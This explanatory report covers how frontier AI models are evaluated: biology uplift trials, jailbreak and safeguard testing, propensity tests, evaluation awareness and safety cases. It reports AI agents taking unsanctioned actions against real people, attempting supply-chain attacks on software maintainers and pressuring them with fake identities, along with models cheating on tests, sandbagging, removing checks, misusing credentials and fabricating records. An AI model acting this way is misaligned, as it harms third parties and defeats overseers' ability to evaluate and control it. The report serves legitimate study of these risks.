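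Even a clear trial result would need to be converted into an estimate of risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift. This is a considered guess, but it illustrates that risk need not rise in proportion to laboratory uplift.

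### What the trial says about newer models

The trial provides little evidence about the models of 2026. Participants did most of the work before they gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended. Whether newer models would help more depends largely on why the 2025 models helped so little.

One explanation is that laboratory work requires *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that people gain by doing or watching. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey it better than text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. If a lack of tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, improving written advice might make little difference.

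The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. The Hindustan Times article quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, as saying that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis of the trial's transcripts by SecureBio and the think tank RAND, also finds that models frequently gave incorrect advice. For example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to assemble them, while a 2026 model got both right. This explanation fits the DNA assembly results well, since participants with models asked for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

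Both explanations are probably partly true, but the second is more worrying because developers are already fixing the problem. Inexperience may also not be much of a barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this argument some support, as more than half of the novices without models grew human cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult.

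Better answers in a transcript do not prove that novices would succeed in the laboratory, because novices would still have to ask good questions and carry out the advice. Only another trial could show whether they would succeed, and as of early November 2026 nobody appears to have published a randomised wet-lab trial of 2026 models.

### Testing safeguards

A capable model is less dangerous if safeguards stop attackers from using its capabilities. To test the safeguards, evaluators first list the kinds of help that the model should refuse to give and decide what counts as a failure. A team then tries to get the prohibited help within an agreed limit on time or money, and records how much it used. Someone with the right expertise should check the answers, because a model that agrees to help with a weapon may give advice that is of little use to an attacker. UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating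 misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* presents five principles for such evaluations as a step-by-step plan.

The effort needed to get past a model's safeguards is a more useful measure than success alone, because a skilled team with enough time will often succeed. That effort can also vary widely between kinds of misuse. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies says his team needed about five hours to get one model to help with a narrow category of biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful categories. He attributes the difference to companies' investment in protecting against particular kinds of misuse. A claim that a model is "robust" therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of misuse.

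The effort testers record may differ from what a real attacker would need. Testers are often more skilled than the attacker in the threat scenario, which makes the safeguards look weaker than they would be in practice. Developers may also detect and close suspicious accounts, and a test of the model alone misses this protection. A safeguard test also does not show whether the help obtained would get anyone closer to a weapon. Evaluators need expert probing or an uplift trial to assess that.

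### Cost, time, realism and ethics

The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR. Its cost falls between METR's figures for two leading biology benchmarks, about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. METR argues that the shortage of people who can organise such trials is a bigger obstacle than money. Evaluators can rerun a benchmark on each new model at little extra cost, though this advantage shrinks if the benchmark becomes too easy within months. Expert probing and safeguard tests need no laboratory or recruits, so they can fit into a much shorter period before a release.

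Of the three methods, uplift trials give the most realistic picture of what people can do with a model's help, but the wet-lab evidence so far mainly concerns novices. A trial of whether models help teams of experts design new weapons would be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define. Expert probing can at least examine such scenarios. Safeguard tests can give the most realistic picture of access if the team tests the product that customers use.

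None of these methods reproduces the event that regulators fear. Steph Guerra of RAND points out, in a Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times, that a complete test in biology would require someone to make a real weapon. The 2025 trial used a virus that cannot replicate by itself, with approval from an ethics board and a biosafety committee. Regulators must therefore use results from a safe virus to judge the risk from a dangerous one, which may be harder to make. Records from the other two methods may contain dangerous instructions or working ways around a safeguard, so evaluators have to keep these details confidential, as they do with sensitive test questions.

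### Trials that outlast their models

Developers typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and a planned release. A wet-lab trial takes months, so customers may be using a different model by the time the results are ready. Companies launched four new frontier models during the 2025 trial, according to METR's post. Hong and colleagues published their paper in February 2026, almost six months after the last session.

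METR's post proposes running trials about twice a year, separately from any one model release. Between trials, developers would keep running benchmarks on every model, and each new trial would show how far the benchmark scores could be trusted. Testing several models in one trial would save money, since most of the costs are fixed, but it can make the result harder to interpret. Participants in the 2025 trial could switch between models, so the trial could not measure how much any one model helped.

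This plan depends on being able to act after a release. If a trial finds that a model is more dangerous than expected, a company that hosts the model can strengthen its safeguards. Nobody can do that for copies people have already downloaded, so for an openly released model the evidence has to come before the release. METR's post also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because good filters take months to develop.

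Capacity for such trials may grow. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant partly to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon.

### A minimum standard for safeguards

Safeguards are easier to measure against a common standard than uplift is, because evaluators can try the same attacks on every model. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) did this for FAR.AI, a research non-profit, in *AI Security Leaderboard*. In July 2026 they tested four models with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 that experts had helped to design. They looked for *universal jailbreaks*, which they define as attacks that succeed on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical weapons,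 biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that random attacks found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. With expert guidance, the numbers rose to 385 and 231 from half as many attempts. It reports none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Based on the random attacks, it estimates that finding one universal jailbreak would cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For the other two models, it puts the cost at more than $14,000, if such a jailbreak exists. These figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

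FAR.AI's *Minimal Standard for Safeguards* turns this kind of test into a requirement. It covers mass-casualty weapons and cyberattack, and specifies a set of common attacks and ways of combining them. A model's safeguards should prevent any attack of these kinds that is known or easy to find from reliably getting usable help. The standard requires only defences that developers have described publicly and that several already use, so a developer can hardly object that it is impossible to meet. Timm and colleagues acknowledge, though, that meeting it does not make a model secure, because it leaves out other attacks and other harms.

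A regulator that adopted a similar test would need to consider carefully what counts as "reliably". An attack that works on 70% of dangerous requests would not count as universal in FAR.AI's test, but it might be enough for an attacker. The regulator would also have to decide how much of the test to publish. Developers need to know what they must defend against, but if they know every attack in advance, they can block those attacks and little else. FAR.AI withheld some of its attacks.

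GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* proposes requirements that a fuller standard could include. Developers would report how often safeguards block harmless requests, since a model could pass any safeguard test by refusing to discuss biology. They would also report how well the model performs once someone has bypassed its safeguards. Finally, they would assess each major version of the product separately, because a company may offer the same model with different protections to different customers.

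GovAI also wants the requirements to become stricter as a model's potential uplift increases, which is the most important difference between the two proposals. FAR.AI bases its minimum on what other developers already do. This makes it practical to apply now, but common practice could be too weak for a much more capable model. GovAI sketches graded "safeguard levels" that would indicate which attackers a product can withstand. For example, a cost of $14,000 might stop a lone novice but would be little obstacle to a government.

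## How do evaluators test what a model tends to do?

A model can cause harm even when nobody is trying to misuse it. Evaluators measure this tendency with *propensity tests*. They build a scenario that gives the model a goal and an opportunity to misbehave, run it many times, and report the share of runs in which the model misbehaves.

Evaluators can test for almost any misbehaviour that worries them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gave models the role of research assistant at an AI company and tested whether they would sabotage safety research. The UK AI Security Institute has also counted how often models try to cheat in its cyber evaluations by taking out-of-scope or prohibited actions to reach the goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%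 of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

### An accident and the test that followed

The institute's best-known propensity test grew out of an accident. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges using 122 runs across seven models. It had given the agents live internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) recounts that agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

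Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the percentages of runs affected (21% and 3%) are not reliable estimates of how often each model behaves this way. The institute had also misconfigured some prompts, which led agents to conclude wrongly that they could not solve the challenge within its limits. This explains only part of the behaviour, since in some runs the agents had what they needed and still went outside those limits. OpenAI points out that nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. The institute says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

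To study the behaviour safely, the institute built a test in which agents could not reach anyone. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. A language model wrote 100 scenarios, each a difficult hacking challenge with a stated target, in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Most runs started from a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed. A second model, called the auditor, simulated the network by inventing the response to every command. The evaluators ran each scenario five times, with a limit of 200 turns. Language models graded the transcripts, and people checked the grading.

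The institute ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, again with the cyber classifiers off and without asking the model to attack outsiders. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried out a complete attack on an outside software project in 29.2% of its runs. Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. These figures describe the models without OpenAI's classifiers, which are one of their main protections and would probably have blocked much of this activity.

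In November the institute published results for eight models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% of runs or fewer, and two of them, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, in none.

### What the rate depends on

Astra's 29.2% is a share of runs in these scenarios, most of which left the model stuck on a problem it had already failed to solve. It does not mean that Astra would attack somebody in 29% of customers' tasks.

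Small changes to a scenario can greatly change the measured rate. Souly and colleagues picked the ten scenarios that had most often produced the behaviour in early testing, and Astra completed the attack in 26 of 50 runs on them. When they added one sentence to the instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the number fell to 4 of 49. Astra's measured rate is therefore 52%, 29% or 8%, depending on which scenarios the evaluators use and how clearly they word the rules, and none of these is the true rate. The comparison still shows that a clear rule greatly reduces the behaviour but does not reliably stop it.

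The harness affects the rate too. In the ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. No person was there to answer, so the harness sent its standard message telling the model to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as approval in 44% of runs. A reply of "no" might well have produced a much lower rate.

Even the ranking of models can change with the test. OpenAI's system card, the report it published with Astra, describes the model as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks. According to the security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the simulation produced 34 of the more serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, the reverse of the institute's order. Both results can be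 true, because ordinary coding work rarely involves a nearly impossible task and a tempting way round it. A regulator concerned about office use would learn more from OpenAI's figures, while one concerned about agents that work alone on hard problems would learn more from the institute's. Even a low rate can produce many flags when a model is widely used. Astra's 34 flags come to about one in 1,600 tasks, or more than 600 a day for a model that handled a million similar tasks daily.

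A low rate can also reflect a lack of skill, so propensity is hard to separate from capability in a test. When Järviniemi and colleagues analysed the models' written reasoning, they found that Opus 5.5 usually held back because an attack would be harmful or out of scope, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. Both scored zero, but GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring because a more capable model with the same inclinations might get past those obstacles. The institute thinks this may partly explain why the rate rose from GPT-5.5 to Sol and then to Astra.

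A model's answers about what it would do are a poor guide to its behavior, though asking takes far less work than running a test. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the record of the July attack to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either asked Mythos 5 about the situation or let it carry on in a simulation. With 16 such edits, the model typically answered that an attack would harm a real person, yet it continued the attack in all 25 simulated runs. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

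### Evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in use, just as drivers slow down when they see a speed camera.

Passing a test can be much weaker evidence that a model is trustworthy if untrustworthy models recognise the test. Suppose that a trustworthy model always passes, and that an untrustworthy one passes 20% of the time if it does not recognise the test but 90% of the time if it does. A regulator who starts out 50% confident that a model is trustworthy should become about 83% confident after it passes if untrustworthy models would not recognise the test (1/1.2), but only about 53% confident if they would (1/1.9).

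Evaluators usually detect a model's awareness of being tested by reading its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, and counting how often it mentions a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, reported that awareness measured this way had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study published by OpenAI researchers in November 2026 that found much higher rates in six models. Their reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of comparable cases from real use. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within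 a few months.

These percentages come from different tests, so they don't show a trend. Results also depend on the measurement method. In only 2% of runs on the institute's scenarios did Mythos 5's reasoning mention that it might be in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended. When the researchers asked afterwards what the task was for, 45% of its answers identified such a test. The second figure may be too high, because asking about the task's purpose can itself suggest a test.

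Another method is to show models transcripts from both evaluations and real use, and measure how well they tell the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark for this and identifies two sources of bias in earlier work. First, the choice of model that generated the real-use transcripts accounted for about 11% of the variance in the measurements and could change how models ranked. Second, prompts chosen because they produced high awareness scores in one model could do no better than chance on another.

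### Does awareness change behaviour?

A model could recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. To find out whether recognising a test affects its behaviour, researchers have to vary that recognition and hold everything else fixed.

Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 partway through a task to test whether its remarks about being evaluated affected its behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that removing these remarks raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is good evidence that the remarks affected o3's behaviour, though o3 is now an old model.

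A cruder method is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes adding a line to a coding task saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, the share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The findings come from a couple of days' work on one environment, and the post calls them very tentative. The contrast is still worrying because, if it holds up, an evaluator could see a large improvement between two versions when much of the change was in how the newer one responds to tests.

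Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. OpenAI's November study tested whether models respect warnings, and all six models did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Their performance depended on what they thought the evaluators wanted. Runs in which the model's reasoning correctly guessed the test's purpose succeeded 61.3% of the time. The success rate was only 22.8% when the model thought it had to resist malicious instructions planted in its material, presumably because it took the warnings for a trick. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Even so, the study suggests that evaluators cannot correct for awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always worse.

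The British institute also distinguishes *simulation awareness*, a model's recognition that its surroundings are fake. This could lead to worse behaviour, since nobody gets hurt in a simulation. In 89% of Astra's runs in the November study, its reasoning stated that the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24% of Sol's. This could explain some of the difference between the two models' attack rates.

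A model's claim that its environment is simulated is a weak reason to dismiss its misbehaviour, though, because the model can be wrong or reason badly. Astra once called a string of text fake because it had 63 characters, when it had 64. In July, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real maintainer as a simulated character, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that it gave more invalid reasons for this than any other model they compared. OpenAI has found models reasoning that they are in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal, real-world traffic. The institute therefore recommends treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model has said its environment is simulated.

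Good results are harder to interpret. Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5 on the institute's test. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, which would put its true rate in these scenarios below about 1% if the runs were independent. But the newer models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. The institute cannot tell whether they are better behaved or just better at spotting this kind of test.

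### Deliberate underperformance

Evaluation awareness is different from *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Sandbagging matters most in capability tests, because a model that intentionally failed a set of virology questions, for example, would look safer than it was. A model that recognises a test may instead respond by trying its hardest. Even if it does poorly, it is not necessarily sandbagging. The models that ignored warnings in OpenAI's study seem to have tried to pass but misunderstood what passing required.

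Apollo reports that some older models, in a group that includes o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, have strategically underperformed on capability tests. Evaluators cannot detect this from a low score alone, because a model that lacks the ability gets the same score. They need other evidence, such as reasoning that mentions failing on purpose, or a score that jumps after a little further training on the task. A large jump suggests that the model already had the ability, although the training may have taught some of it. The absence of a jump is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, since there may have been too little training to restore the model's performance.

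### More realistic scenarios

The most obvious remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. After Astra detected flaws in an early version of the institute's test, Souly and colleagues gave the auditor tools to calculate details it had been getting wrong, and more opportunity to go back and correct its mistakes. The 89% figure shows that this did not solve the problem. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that an environment realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next. OpenAI has found that models can detect inconsistencies even in simulations built from real conversations.

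Only a real setting is perfectly realistic, and the July incident shows the harm that can result from using one. Tests for dangerous behaviour therefore have to be somewhat artificial.

### Watching models in use

Developers can also observe what models do for customers and staff, in conditions that look less like a test. This gives the most direct evidence of how often models do something in practice. But the evidence arrives only once people are using the model, and it reveals little about situations too rare to have come up yet. A developer can get evidence sooner by using a model internally first, but its own engineers are unlikely to give the model the same range of tasks as the public would.

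Monitors can also miss the behaviour they are meant to detect. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in another incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A monitor that relies on the model's account of what it is doing can miss sincere-sounding mistakes as easily as lies.

OpenAI combines monitoring and fixed tests with *adversarial audits*, in which AI agents use large amounts of computing power to search for ways to make a model misbehave. These audits have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that were blocking their progress and fabricated records. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) explains that such audits do not show how common a fault is in real use, and that their results depend on the auditors' access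 and resources. OpenAI argues that the three methods together give stronger evidence than any one of them. That seems right, because an audit can find a fault nobody had thought of, a fixed test can show whether the next model still has it, and monitoring can show how often it occurs.

### Reading the model's internal states

A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes internally while producing text. Researchers can train a simple detector, called a probe, to find patterns in these numbers that tend to appear when a model recognises a test. Some developers can also suppress such patterns during a test and observe how the model behaves. Both methods require white-box access, which outside evaluators do not usually get.

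In a May 2026 post written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, Apollo argued that this access was becoming necessary because a chain of thought reveals awareness only when the model puts it into words. Anthropic found unspoken awareness in Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for expressed awareness. Another technique, which translates internal states into readable text, found signs of awareness 16% of the time where the model had never mentioned it. When Anthropic suppressed the patterns associated with awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Apollo concludes that evaluators must assume that awareness is always present and materially affects any test that uses only a model's inputs and outputs. It wants outside evaluators to get activations, full chains of thought, the ability to train the model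 further, and any tool that the developer uses to suppress awareness.

Apollo has an interest in this because it evaluates models and would use the access. However, its evidence comes largely from the developers and strongly supports the view that reading a model's reasoning is not enough. OpenAI has since said that its results for Astra underline the need for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear way to verify the chains of thought they relied on heavily.

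The claim that awareness materially affects *every* such test is harder to support. Fable 5.1 barely changed when told about the benchmark, and in OpenAI's study, models did worse in the test than in use. Presuming that results are distorted may still be a sensible precaution, but a regulator can't infer from that presumption how large the distortion is or even its direction.

With white-box methods, a probe's accuracy is also difficult to check outside the examples researchers used to build it, because nobody has an independent record of when a model has recognised a test. Suppressing a pattern may alter more than the model's awareness of the test, so some of the extra misbehaviour could be a side effect. Researchers can test for this by suppressing unrelated patterns of similar strength and comparing the results, but an outside evaluator can do so only with the developer's cooperation.

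Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted by NPR, wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate how they act when they think nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR that results provide little evidence about behaviour outside the settings tested. But he sees fairly strong evidence that when current models game their tasks, they are not doing so for any very long-term goal. If he is right, a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test is more likely to be trying to score well than hiding a long-term plan, but its good behaviour is still no better a guide to what it does in use.

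## What can a regulator conclude from a test result?

A test score describes what one model did in one set of conditions. A regulator usually has to decide something broader, such as whether a developer may release the model, and must infer several further things from the score to do so.

### From a score to a decision

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 30 attempts to break into a simulated copy of a water company's network, and the model never reaches the pump controls, scoring 0 out of 30. A regulator might conclude that the model lacks the capability to attack such networks, and therefore that a criminal group couldn't use it to cut off a town's water, which is the threat scenario. The regulator would then estimate how likely and how severe such harm would be, compare the estimate with a threshold, and probably let the release go ahead.

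*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the main assumptions behind drawing safety conclusions from test results. Inferring a model's capability from its score assumes that the evaluators elicited its abilities adequately, because a model that failed with poor tools might have succeeded with better ones. Inferring from that capability what the model could do in a threat scenario assumes that the test is a valid proxy for the real attack. Failure is reassuring only if an attacker would need the skill that the test measures. If attackers could get a password by tricking an employee, a model that is bad at hacking but good at writing convincing emails could still help them. A regulator who wants to conclude that the model is safe in general must also assume that the evaluators have thought of every other route to serious harm, such as contaminating a reservoir.

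Barnett and Thiergart say less about the later steps, since the testing process they describe goes straight from the result to an action. Those steps also involve assumptions. An estimate of likelihood and severity depends on guesses about how many groups would try, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. Comparing the estimate with a threshold assumes that the threshold is in the right place, and the action is only worth taking if it would reduce the risk.

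These assumptions are easier to defend for misuse than for a model that causes harm on its own. For misuse, evaluators only have to be as thorough as the attackers, and they can gain an advantage by testing a version without safety training while the public gets monitored access. They lose much of this advantage if the developer lets anyone download the model. A model acting on its own might find routes to harm that no human has considered, or deliberately underperform on the test. Barnett and Thiergart think it is currently unclear how anyone could justify the assumptions in that case.

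Regulators may also want to apply a result to the developer's next model. They would then have to assume that milder warning signs will appear before the dangerous capability does, and early enough for somebody to notice them. Google DeepMind has relied on a similar assumption, that if a model stays below an "alert threshold", the models the company develops before the next regular test will not reach the dangerous level either. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can yet predict the size of the gap between the warning signs and the dangerous capability, or even whether there will be one. It therefore seems sensible for regulators to give every reassuring result an expiry date.

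### Why a failure proves less than a success

A single genuine success proves that a model can do the test task under the test conditions. The regulator should still check that the model didn't cheat and ask how closely the task resembles the real danger, but doesn't need to ask whether the evaluators tried hard enough. A failure might only mean that the model refused or that the evaluators didn't elicit its full ability.

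Even when elicitation is good, chance limits what a run of failures can show. If a model's true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no success in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is about 9.5% for 30 runs without a success and about 1% for 300. Dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same answers. A rate of 9.5% would be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, so 0 out of 30 should not reassure the water company much.

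The limit also applies only to the conditions tested. A flaw in the prompt, harness or simulated network affects every run that uses the same set-up, so adding more runs does not remove it. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a capability that would succeed in 10% of well-run attempts, and a 20% chance that some flaw would make every attempt fail. After 30 failures, the probability that the model has the capability drops to about 19%. After 300 failures, it is still about 17%. If better elicitation cut the chance of a flaw to 5%, 30 failures would bring the probability down to about 8%. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore often spend it on trying different approaches before repeating the same one.

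### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A *capability threshold* requires action when a model can do a specified thing, such as guide a novice through making a weapon. A *risk threshold* limits the probability and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from other industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In British nuclear regulation, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

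Nobody could show that a foundation model meets limits like these by counting failed attempts. Ruling out a success rate above one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a success. The comparison is imperfect, because a successful run in a test is not a catastrophe, but it shows that testing alone provides far less assurance than other industries expect.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because regulators ultimately care about harm, but they think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to base release decisions on. A strict risk limit could also tempt developers to produce artificially low estimates. They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which evaluators can check more reliably.

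Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most one successful attack on a water company every ten years. If ten groups a year attempt such an attack, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most one percentage point (10 × 0.01 = 0.1 extra successful attacks a year). Evaluators would then look for the test score that corresponds to that rise and use it as the capability threshold. If 100 groups a year attempt an attack, the permitted rise falls to 0.1 percentage points. Nobody knows the number of groups precisely, so the threshold would be rough, but the regulator could see which guess it depended on and debate that guess.

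A threshold also has to be clear enough to apply. A good test, from *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is whether several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model had reached it. Who sets the threshold matters too. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable, but companies have mostly set their own thresholds so far.

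### If-then commitments and safety margins

An *if-then commitment* sets out in advance what action to take if a model reaches a capability threshold. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives the example of a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Under the commitment, the developer could deploy the model only in ways that would reliably stop determined people from getting that advice, and would also have to make theft of the model by terrorists highly unlikely. A developer that couldn't meet these conditions should not deploy the model, or even store it.

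With this approach, people who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can still agree on what to do if one does. But it is hard to tell when the condition has been met. People can disagree about what counts as a "substantial chance", and a developer that waits for proof may act too late.

A *safety margin* requires a developer to act before a test score reaches the threshold considered dangerous. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance with the AI Act. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), the code calls for a margin that allows for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that people manage to get round. If a developer considers 60% on a test dangerous, and better prompts have previously added 15 points to similar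 scores, it should act at 45% or lower. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave such margins out. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarising the code, says that developers must quantify the margin, which is hard because the most important errors are still undiscovered.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Developers of nuclear plants and other hazardous systems already write them. Unlike an if-then commitment, a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under an if-then commitment, a release can go ahead unless somebody finds a dangerous capability, but a regulator that requires a safety case can refuse the release because the developer's argument is weak.

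*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, by Schuett, Williams and colleagues, suggests that developers start with a simple safety argument that any model below certain capability thresholds poses an acceptable risk, and that their model is below them. This is an *inability* argument. In a *control* argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause serious harm but claims that restrictions will prevent it. In the example from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), the developer would also have to show that nobody will steal the model or modify it to remove those restrictions.

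Google DeepMind published an inability argument about its 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The argument concerned *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it both understood its own situation and had the stealth of a highly skilled human. It then used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

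Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining DeepMind's argument that Gemini lacks the abilities needed for scheming. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) conclude that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini did not show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it would lack them in actual use. Among other problems, DeepMind had not ruled out that Gemini deliberately underperformed.

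The reviewers also dispute the premise that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The fault was accidental, but it shows that one bad change can get past ordinary checks without anyone hiding it. Their other main example, a faulty software release that lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is weaker because the loss is well below the $1 billion the reviewers use to define severe harm.

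The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on a release or had written it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. They could find these faults only because DeepMind had published its reasoning rather than just stating that the model had passed its tests.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks DeepMind's argument to rely more on control, and even says there is a strong case for dropping the inability part. One advantage is that if a model recognises that it is being tested, this is a serious problem for a claim of inability but does not affect the control arguments in the same way. Control arguments also need demanding evidence, because someone has to test whether the restrictions would hold against a model trying to get round them.

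Safety cases may also suit foundation models less well than they suit nuclear plants. Ziosi and colleagues point out that engineers designed safety cases for mature technologies, and that they become less useful when risks are numerous or poorly understood. A well-organised argument that misses the most important hazard could make a regulator more confident than it should be.

### Can evaluations establish safety?

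Evaluations can show that a model is unsafe but cannot prove that it is safe, according to 13 of the 16 experts whom the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed in 2024. The institute concluded that regulators also need tools such as incident reporting and monitoring after release. It considered evaluations most useful for exploring risks, somewhat less useful for investigating a particular model or company, and least ready to serve as the basis for a licence.

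*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an independent study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, argues that no single method is enough and that a simple score cannot capture a model's risk. A highly capable model is not necessarily high-risk, and a less capable one can still be dangerous. To save money, Vanschoren proposes an initial test of general ability, followed by detailed safety tests for models that do well on it and for any model meant for sensitive uses. This is practical, but a less capable model with unusual knowledge of pathogens, the kind Vanschoren warns about, could score too low on the initial test to receive the detailed ones.

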